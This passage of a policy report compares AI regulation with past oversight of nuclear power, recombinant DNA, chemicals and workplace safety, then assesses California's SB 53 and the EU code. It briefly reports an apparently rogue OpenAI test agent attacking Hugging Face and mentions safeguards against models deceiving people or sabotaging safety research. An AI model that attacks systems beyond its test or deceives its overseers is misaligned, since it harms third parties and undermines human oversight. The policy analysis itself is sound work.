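Nuclear power always had binding rules, since the federal government licensed every civilian reactor. The gap was in how companies trained and supervised reactor operators. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission concluded that regulators had paid too much attention to equipment and too little to people.

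According to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), American plants had by then completed about 400 reactor-years without a major accident. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record can't rule out a rate of 3 major accidents per 400 reactor-years, which would mean about one every two years with the roughly 70 reactors in operation.

The utilities set up INPO in 1979 to police themselves. It inspects plants, trains staff and analyses operating problems. Once a year, the chief executives meet privately and see a ranking of their plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and that the country has not had a nuclear accident since INPO was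 founded.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book on this transformation, describes INPO as a surprising success. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could punish a plant that ignored INPO's advice. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the chemical industry, mentions two occasions when INPO gave its assessment of a plant to the NRC. On one of them, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

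The utilities also had a financial reason to watch each other, because federal law makes them share the cost of a major accident at any plant. Devanney adds in *Why is INPO far more effective* that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. He gives INPO's inspectors much more credit than the NRC's, but both organizations changed their practices after the accident, and we can't tell from the safety record alone which of them made plants safer.

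The damaged reactor never ran again. Wallace counts 100 cancelled plants after the accident and 32 years without a new licence. Utilities were already cancelling orders because of rising costs and weak demand for electricity, so the accident didn't cause all of this. Still, it gave every company in the industry a reason to care about the worst-run plant.

The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman said any such organization would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The same condition matters for AI, because frontier developers could inspect and rank each other through an association, but the United States has no AI regulator to take a report about a member that refused to improve. Peer pressure may also fail to reach newcomers. Camacho reports that several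 nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO.

### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus could escape from a laboratory. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world, in a published letter, to postpone the most worrying experiments. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger.

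The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. They weren't a statute, but an institution that broke them could lose its federal grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, tried a genetic treatment on two patients abroad without the required approval and lost federal funding as a result.

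The guidelines were voluntary for companies that did not take NIH money. Congress debated bills to bind those companies too but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, however, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city.

Nobody has traced an illness or environmental damage to these early experiments. That doesn't prove the precautions worked, because the danger may have been small anyway. The NIH started to relax its rules within three years, and the feared harm still did not appear, which suggests the original rules were stricter than routine experiments needed. Scientists lost some time to the rules, but the NIH could easily loosen them as it learned more.

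Neither the scientists' agreement at Asilomar nor American grant conditions could stop the Soviet Union from using genetic engineering in a secret biological weapons programme.

Asilomar's success would be hard to repeat with AI. The biologists mostly worked at universities, had few products to sell and depended on a public agency, the NIH, for money, while frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers. Federal contracts could give the government some of the influence the NIH had, but only over companies that want those contracts.

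### Did Responsible Care make chemical companies cleaner?

Four histories can suggest explanations but are too few to test them. King and Lenox could compare hundreds of chemical manufacturers, because only some took part in Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety programme.

The chemical industry's main American trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had led public trust to collapse. All members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They set their own targets and assessed their own progress, much as AI companies do with their safety frameworks. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so for poor performance.

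King and Lenox's 2000 paper covers 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996. The researchers used the toxic emissions reports that facilities had to file with the EPA, and gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals. They then estimated how much a facility would be expected to pollute based on its size and branch of the industry, and classed a company as dirty for its type if its facilities emitted more than expected.

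Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a tenth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement, but statistically significant.

King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between members and non-members. The effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Few companies had joined or left after 1990, so the test had few changes in membership to measure. They therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme slowed companies down, but are more confident that it did not speed them up.

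The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. In one of the paper's models, the yearly rate of reduction rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. Without a comparison to non-members, the association could have credited Responsible Care with a decline that was happening anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger questioned King and Lenox's methods in an early version of their own research, pointing out that companies chose whether to join and that the production figures were unreliable. For example, a facility whose output fell by 20% might report its production ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80. To reduce the problem of companies choosing whether to join, they looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but should not directly affect pollution at the facility in question, such as conditions at its other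 facilities.

The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership in the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The early version had found increases of 7–9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some of its models, so the exact figure depends a good deal on the method.

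But the same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. When they used a second method, matching similar plants, they estimated a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

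Companies may have taken accidents more seriously than routine pollution because an explosion destroys their own property and makes the news, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, voluntary AI safety programmes should work best against failures that embarrass the developer or cost it money, and worst against harm to outsiders that nobody can trace to the developer.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its Responsible Care programme. The programme may therefore have protected its members' reputations even while they lagged behind other companies on pollution.

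The association required outside certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. These results are discouraging for the White House Accord, which also relies on outside auditors without adding penalties. But auditing isn't always useless. In an experiment in India, auditors' reports became more accurate when the companies they audited no longer chose and paid them.

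### What random safety inspections achieved in California

The effect of workplace inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit after an accident. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so an inspection can appear to cause an improvement that would have happened without it. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided this problem for some of its inspections between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing workplaces in dangerous industries.

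*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that Cal/OSHA had not chosen. Each pair came from the same industry and part of the state. It took injury counts from workers' compensation claims instead of company logs, because inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous. The table combines the published results with those in Levine's testimony to Congress.

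| Outcome after an inspection | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −9.4% | −17.7% to −2.1% |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | −51.3% to −8.3% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The results are good evidence against large job losses, because the confidence interval for the effect on employment barely goes below zero. They are less informative about sales, which could have fallen by as much as 8%. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The reduction in injuries seemed to last for at least five years. In his testimony, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) estimated that each inspection saved roughly $230,000 in medical costs,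 lost production and lost earnings over that period, though he acknowledged that this figure relied on many assumptions.

Levine compared the research to a clinical trial, but the Department of Labor rated the evidence only "moderate" in its review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. The researchers did not know exactly which companies had been in the draw, so they had to find a comparison group themselves. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more credible.

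The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to select workplaces for inspection from 13,251 with very high injury rates. Those selected had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Selection had no significant effect on the businesses' performance.

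The 3% probably understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the selected workplaces were not inspected and about a quarter of those not selected were inspected later. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. It also estimates that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

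Reviews of the wider research disagree about how strong the evidence is. The Institute for Work & Health found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they lead to citations and penalties. A Cochrane review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, also concluded that inspections help in the long term, but rated the evidence as low to very low quality and found the effect of fines uncertain.

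Safety law already covered all of these workplaces, so the studies measure the benefit of enforcing rules and provide little evidence about the benefit of having them. They also don't show that regulation is generally cheap. Europe's privacy law, for example, had measurable costs for businesses.

### What carries over to AI

AI changes much faster than any of these industries did. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and as of December 2026 it has existed for less time than Congress took to pass the drug bill. Many generations of models would be released during a five-year delay in AI law. Fast change also makes detailed rules go out of date, which is a reason to revise them often, as the NIH does with its guidelines.

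Having few frontier developers makes oversight easier. A regulator could inspect all of them every year, and they could monitor each other as nuclear operators do. But nuclear utilities barely competed, and they shared the cost of accidents, whereas AI companies compete hard for the same customers and no law makes them pay for each other's failures. A small industry is also difficult to study. A California study needed 818 workplaces to detect a 9% fall in injuries, and no comparable experiment is possible with a dozen developers.

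Recalls will be much less useful for some AI models than they were for medicines. Inspectors could retrieve 98% of Elixir Sulfanilamide because each bottle was in one place and nobody was making more. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, a hosted model, even faster. But an open-weight model, like a persistent chemical, is hard to retrieve once released, so a rule that takes effect afterward may come too late.

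Harm from AI may also be hard to recognize. The Elixir's victims died of kidney failure soon after taking the same product, so doctors quickly identified the cause. Mesothelioma is usually caused by asbestos, but it appears decades after exposure. Many other chemicals cause diseases that can also arise without them. The incidents of 2026 showed that victims of AI harm often can't tell whose model was responsible unless its developer tells them.

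The Responsible Care studies depended on emissions reports that federal law required companies to publish. King and Lenox note that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent database of incidents, so a voluntary safety programme could fail for years without outsiders being able to tell. A reporting requirement would help even people who doubt that AI needs stricter rules, because they could use the reports to check whether companies are managing without such rules.

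None of the four cases shows what happens if the first major failure is too large to recover from. Medicine and nuclear power got better rules after accidents because enough people and institutions survived to write them. Recombinant DNA research had a good outcome, but its dangers turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared, and nobody knows yet whether the same is true of AI.

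## What have the first binding AI laws changed, and what do such laws cost?

The first laws on frontier AI have a much shorter record than the laws on medicines or chemicals. By December 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission had been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models for four months.

### What did SB 53 change?

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, but most of them already had one. California's Office of Emergency Services acknowledges this on its reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but adds that not every developer reported consistently. The table separates what developers already did from what the law added.

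| Conduct | Before the law | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had one by December 2025 | Compulsory for large developers, who must also follow it |
| Publishing a report with each new model | Common among the leading developers | Compulsory |
| Telling the state about risks from internal use | No regular channel | Confidential summaries, every three months by default |
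| Telling the state about serious incidents | No regular channel | Compulsory for a narrow class of incidents |
| Running particular tests or meeting a safety standard | The company's choice | Still the company's choice |

The law's main effect on frameworks is that a company can now be fined for ignoring its own. California also receives new information about internal use, but the summaries may not contain much. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers have little guidance on what to report. They suggest covering a model's capabilities, how staff use it, the safeguards, and who is in charge of them.

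SB 53 lets a company decide almost all of what its framework contains. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the company has to explain only "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risks. SB 53 does not require companies to improve on the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave these frameworks in 2025.

Another California law, AB 2013, shows how companies may use this freedom. It requires developers to describe the data they used to train generative AI. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents, but OpenAI's was short and general, and Google covered everything from advertising to YouTube in one brief statement. xAI challenged the law, complaining that the disclosures would give others a "roadmap" to how it develops its models.

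It is too early to say how much California has learned from the incident reports. The state's first annual summary of these confidential reports is due in 2027 and will not identify companies. The attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold.

### Two cases against OpenAI

SB 53 faced a test within six weeks of taking effect. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first of its models that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

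OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. But OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

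Any law that holds a company to its own plan has this weakness. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and chose the tests that showed the rule did not apply. To win a penalty, the state would have to prove that OpenAI had misread its own document. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law includes no routine checks. This case, in which a watchdog read public documents, fits that prediction. Still, SB 53 made some difference. Before 2026, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise, and OpenAI would not have had to defend its conduct as lawful.

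On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, but he relied on older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance (unreasonably interfering with the public's rights) and of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta says OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it. He wants civil penalties and a court order changing the company's practices, according to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

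Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. If Bonta wins, a general law will have done more than SB 53 to control testing inside a company. If he loses because no law governed how OpenAI ran its tests, legislators will have a stronger reason to write one.

### The gaps California wants to close

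Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. California trusts companies to manage their risks and then checks their claims, but the checking is the least developed part. Their Carnegie report recommends that California get fuller incident reports, build up its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also lists basic choices the state must make as it implements the law, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

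Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is harsher, concluding that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". That criticism is fair for the published frameworks but less fair for the incident reports, which cover past events.

Governor Newsom's administration published its own proposals on the day of Bonta's suit. They would set minimum safety standards and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Officials could also order a model shut down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials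 would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order afterward.

None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts. In September, the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked developers to negotiate a voluntary pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. They said that AI would probably advance faster than governments could respond, and that the pact should not replace further laws (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

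### Europe's code of practice

By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. The large Chinese developers were not among the first signatories.

Meta must comply with the act even though it refused to sign the code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the law, while others have to demonstrate compliance another way. Signatories with the most powerful models must give their safety frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, but not all of them have to publish the full text. Mistral, for example, had no public framework in June 2026 but could have filed one privately.

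The code has more requirements than SB 53, including measurable levels of risk and a point at which risk becomes unacceptable. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticizes it for giving companies too little guidance on how to turn these requirements into a working system. This lack of detail gives developers room to find better methods, but makes it harder for them to know when they have done enough.

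The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge it. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, it opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. An AI developer releases several generations of models in two years. It is also hard to tell how much the AI Act has changed companies' precautions, because the leading developers had begun publishing frameworks before its duties applied.

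### What if legislators choose the wrong test?

Opponents of early regulation worry that laws based on today's guesses will stay in force after those guesses no longer hold. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, criticizes the California and New York laws for "rigid definitions and thresholds" that he expects to become outdated. He would rather let companies experiment, tolerate small and varied errors, and learn from them. Even Singer et al., who support SB 53, accept that acting too soon can entrench ineffective policies.

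The threshold for computing power shows why this concern is serious. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 required roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. That is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the Californian one. Yet R1, a model DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

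The European Commission can classify a model below the computing threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but the legislature has to adopt it. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because a law that covered only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", KQED reports. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses computing power to determine which models it covers.

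Safety tests can become outdated even faster, as Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge did. If Congress had required those tests in 2023, companies might still be running them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency over detailed technical rules because the technology changes faster than such rules can.

This is a good argument against detailed statutes, but a weaker one against a law that lets a regulator revise its tests. It also applies to weak laws. Congress left the ineffective 1976 chemicals law in place for 40 years, and a federal AI law that required only disclosure could be just as hard to replace, especially if it also prevented states from setting stricter rules.

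State laws create a separate problem. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so a rule made in Sacramento can affect customers in Texas who had no vote on it, and Frazier objects to this on democratic grounds. The rules may also diverge as states amend them. California's proposed 48-hour limit would be shorter than New York's 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that small disagreements over definitions and scope have often been major obstacles to legislation. A federal law could solve this problem, and it need not be weak. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes that the prospect of a presidential veto will keep it light.

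### Who can afford to comply?

Compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a safety law required a developer to spend $5 million a year on lawyers, reports and staff, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors more.

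Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in May 2018, provides some evidence. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. One week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Overall, these effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

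SB 53 protects small companies from most of this because its heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would carry a greater risk, because a new company would need the government's approval before selling a covered model.

Companies can also influence what a law says. Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where an industry gains so much influence over its regulation that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. AI companies have so far mostly tried to weaken or prevent rules. Meta lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024, and groups affiliated with the company opposed New York's RAISE Act in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Eight members of Congress from California also opposed SB 1047, an unusual intervention according to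 Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

SB 1047 would have banned some releases, required audits and created a dedicated board. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 did none of this and that legislators weakened it further after industry lobbying. Legislators may have found some of the objections convincing, so this doesn't prove regulatory capture. But companies also used their influence to get less regulation, so people who fear capture can't conclude from this history that less regulation would prevent it.

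In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which Engadget called a complete reversal. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more cautious, noting that a letter OpenAI sent Newsom in 2025 warned about fragmented regulation but never mentioned SB 53. The monitoring OpenAI proposed would be useful after the Hugging Face attack, but it would also cost smaller laboratories proportionally more, so the company could be motivated by safety, commercial interest or both.

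California depends on AI companies for revenue, which gives it a reason to treat them gently, although Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI. The L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that AI-related companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

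People also move between the two sides. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped write the Carnegie report on SB 53 and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, has joined OpenAI, and another contributor went to California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves suggest that governments and AI companies recruit from the same small group of experts, which can make a regulator more competent but less independent. They are not evidence that the report is biased.

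### Lost products and late releases

The best-known evidence that technology regulation can destroy useful products also comes from the GDPR. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that after the law took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters.

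Many of the apps that left may have had few users, so these counts could exaggerate the loss. The researchers therefore used data on app use to estimate how much people valued the apps and what it cost developers to launch them. They then modeled the long-run market with and without the law, and estimated that the GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. The decline in new apps mattered because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so when they launch fewer, fewer successful ones appear.

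Other changes in the app market at the time could explain part of the decline. Almost every app that handled Europeans' personal data had to comply, so there was no similar group of unaffected apps for a clean comparison. The calculation also excludes the value of better privacy, so it doesn't show whether the law's benefits outweighed its costs.

The GDPR applied to hobbyists as well as large companies, and a developer may lose little by abandoning an app. A frontier AI law covers a handful of companies that have each invested billions of dollars and are unlikely to leave the market over a reporting duty. The GDPR result is more relevant to the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software, where many suppliers are small.

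For those uses, the European Commission forecast in 2021 that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system priced at €170,000, and that verifying it would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5% to 9% of the price. These estimates leave out the cost of setting up a quality management system for a company that has none. Since the EU has postponed these duties, nobody can yet measure what full compliance costs.

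Delayed releases are a more immediate drawback. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have sometimes released new models late in the EU and Britain, or not at all. Britain has no frontier AI law, so the AI Act can't explain the delays there. Some EU delays also predate the act. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU in July 2023, about two months after its wide international release, because Ireland's data-protection regulator had privacy questions.

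Users lose something when a model reaches them two months late, but they may benefit if other countries discover a fault first. They would lose much more if a regulator routinely held back models that helped doctors or repaired software flaws, but the state laws in force don't give regulators that power. Investment in California remained very high during SB 53's first year, so the law has not visibly driven investors away. They might have invested more without it, but a law that costs developers so little is unlikely to have made much difference.

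### The resilience argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a different reason not to regulate AI development too tightly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Laboratories may improve models quickly, but hospitals, banks and other organizations take much longer to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full effects to take decades, which would give society time to adapt.

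They also think developers are often poorly placed to stop misuse. When a model writes a polite email to a company's employees, its developer can't tell whether someone will add a malicious link. The email provider and the browser can detect the link, whoever wrote the message. Controls on the model alone would also fail as soon as someone built or leaked an uncontrolled one, which becomes easier as training gets cheaper.

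Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as strict licensing. If most of the economy relied on two or three approved models, one flaw could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm. Governments would strengthen cybersecurity and public health, and let existing regulators supervise AI in medicine, finance or transport.

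OpenAI has made a similar case. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI safety to road safety, where seat belts, traffic laws and better roads made widespread driving safer, the L.A. Times reports. But seat belts became standard in American cars partly because the federal government required manufacturers to fit them, so the comparison supports rules for AI developers as well as stronger defences around their products.

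The resilience argument is also compatible with laws like SB 53. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, because nobody can prepare for dangers they don't know about. They disagree mainly with laws that would let a government decide who may develop or release a model, as the MONITOR Act would.

Critics doubt that society will have decades to adapt. Scott Alexander, writing with the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), replied that people had adopted chatbots very quickly, often without waiting for their employers' approval. He also argued that AI could speed up its own development once it did much of the research, in which case slow purchasing by hospitals, for example, would not limit how capable models became in the laboratory. Later in 2025, members of both camps published a joint article, *Common Ground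 between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They still disagreed about speed, but both wanted developers to be more transparent and governments to be better able to follow what was happening inside AI companies.

### What the events of 2026 suggest

Some of the year's incidents support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own servers, and an ordinary spam filter blocked the false police tip in Philadelphia. Neither defence depended on the model involved or its developer's promises. The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic also included familiar security mistakes.

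The Medicare breach is evidence that defenders can't always be relied on. Services Australia learned about it only from OpenAI. Many schools, clinics and local councils lack the in-house engineers and AI experience that Hugging Face has. Making all of these institutions resilient would take years, and organizations that did not create the danger would pay most of the cost.

The incidents also show a gap in the proposal to rely on sector regulators, because each began at a developer rather than at a hospital or a bank. A medical regulator can decide whether a hospital may use an AI system, but it has no authority over a developer's test in San Francisco that accidentally reaches a government website. Only rules for the developer could have covered that test.

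Resilience may even depend on some control over releases. For example, early access under the June 2026 executive order helps defenders only if the developer agrees to delay the public release. Defenders would lose the extra time if the developer refused, or if a competitor published a similar model for anyone to download.

The incidents in 2026 mainly support rules on how developers contain and monitor their models during tests. None of the incidents caused a catastrophe, so they don't settle whether governments need a power to halt AI development or how fast AI will change society. Rules on testing would not ration access to AI or require officials to predict which models will be dangerous, and OpenAI itself has asked for one.

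## Which consequences of late oversight could not be undone?

The known AI incidents of 2026 seem to have done little lasting damage. If every failure were like these, a country could wait for a serious one before passing a law. Waiting is more dangerous if the first serious failure causes harm that nobody can undo in time or at an acceptable cost.

The table lists five candidates, with a hosted model first for comparison.

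| Consequence | What undoing it would take | Who could do it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful hosted model on sale | Switching off access | The developer | Hours |
| Released open weights | Deleting every copy | Nobody | Never, although websites can remove their own copies within hours |
| Mass deaths or a spreading disease | Nothing restores the dead; vaccines can contain a disease | Health authorities in many countries | About a year for a new vaccine, decades for eradication |
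| Knowledge of how to break encryption | Replacing the encryption | Every organization that uses it | Between 2027 and 2035 on current plans, and never for data already stolen |
| Dependence on AI and concentrated political power | Rebuilding skills, passing new laws or breaking up companies | Employers, voters and legislators | Years to decades |
| AI research that people can no longer review | Returning to an earlier model and repeating the work | The developer | Months, if it kept the records |

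### Released open weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within a day because it was a hosted model. But withdrawing a model doesn't recover the software or instructions that users already got from it, and anyone who had stolen its weights could keep running it.

A model is hard to retrieve once its weights have leaked. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, an early language model, and within about a week somebody posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people who had downloaded the files could keep sharing them. Even if a government made copies harder to find by ordering large platforms to delete a model, it could not tell whether a criminal group still had one. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and users can retrain the old one to remove its safeguards.

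The cost of hardware limits who can use the copies. The largest open-weight models need servers that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a government might still find some users through the data centres where they rent servers. This limit weakens as chips improve and developers fit similar abilities into smaller models.

An irreversible release is not necessarily harmful, and permanence has advantages. Fable 5's customers lost their product overnight, whereas a hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept its model. Open-weight models also usually trail the best hosted ones, so regulators can often see a dangerous ability in a hosted model before anyone can download a model that has it. However, a law passed after an open release can govern only later releases.

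### Deaths, disease and contamination

Compensation can't restore a life, so the practical concern with physical harm is how far it spreads before someone contains it. Britain tested anthrax bombs on Gruinard, a small Scottish island, in 1942 and did not declare it safe until 1990. The contamination stayed on the island, though, and the government knew exactly where it was.

An infectious disease can do much more damage. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine in December. That was exceptionally fast, yet countries had reported about 1.8 million deaths by the end of the year. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and eradicating it took 21 years from the start of the World Health Organization's global campaign.

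If somebody used an AI model to help create a pathogen and then released it, switching the model off afterward would not slow the outbreak. Only a safeguard that worked before the release could prevent all the deaths. Late oversight could therefore allow great harm, but this doesn't show how likely an AI-assisted outbreak is or whether a particular rule would stop one.

Damage from an attack on a power grid is easier to repair, because engineers can replace the equipment. But large transformers can take more than a year to build, and some patients and businesses would not survive a long power cut.

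### Knowledge that nobody can withdraw

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create but hard to solve. In RSA, a common method, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers in an instant, but if the primes are large enough, no published method lets today's computers recover them from the product in a practical time. A powerful quantum computer could do so, so the US standards institute, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" methods that use different problems.

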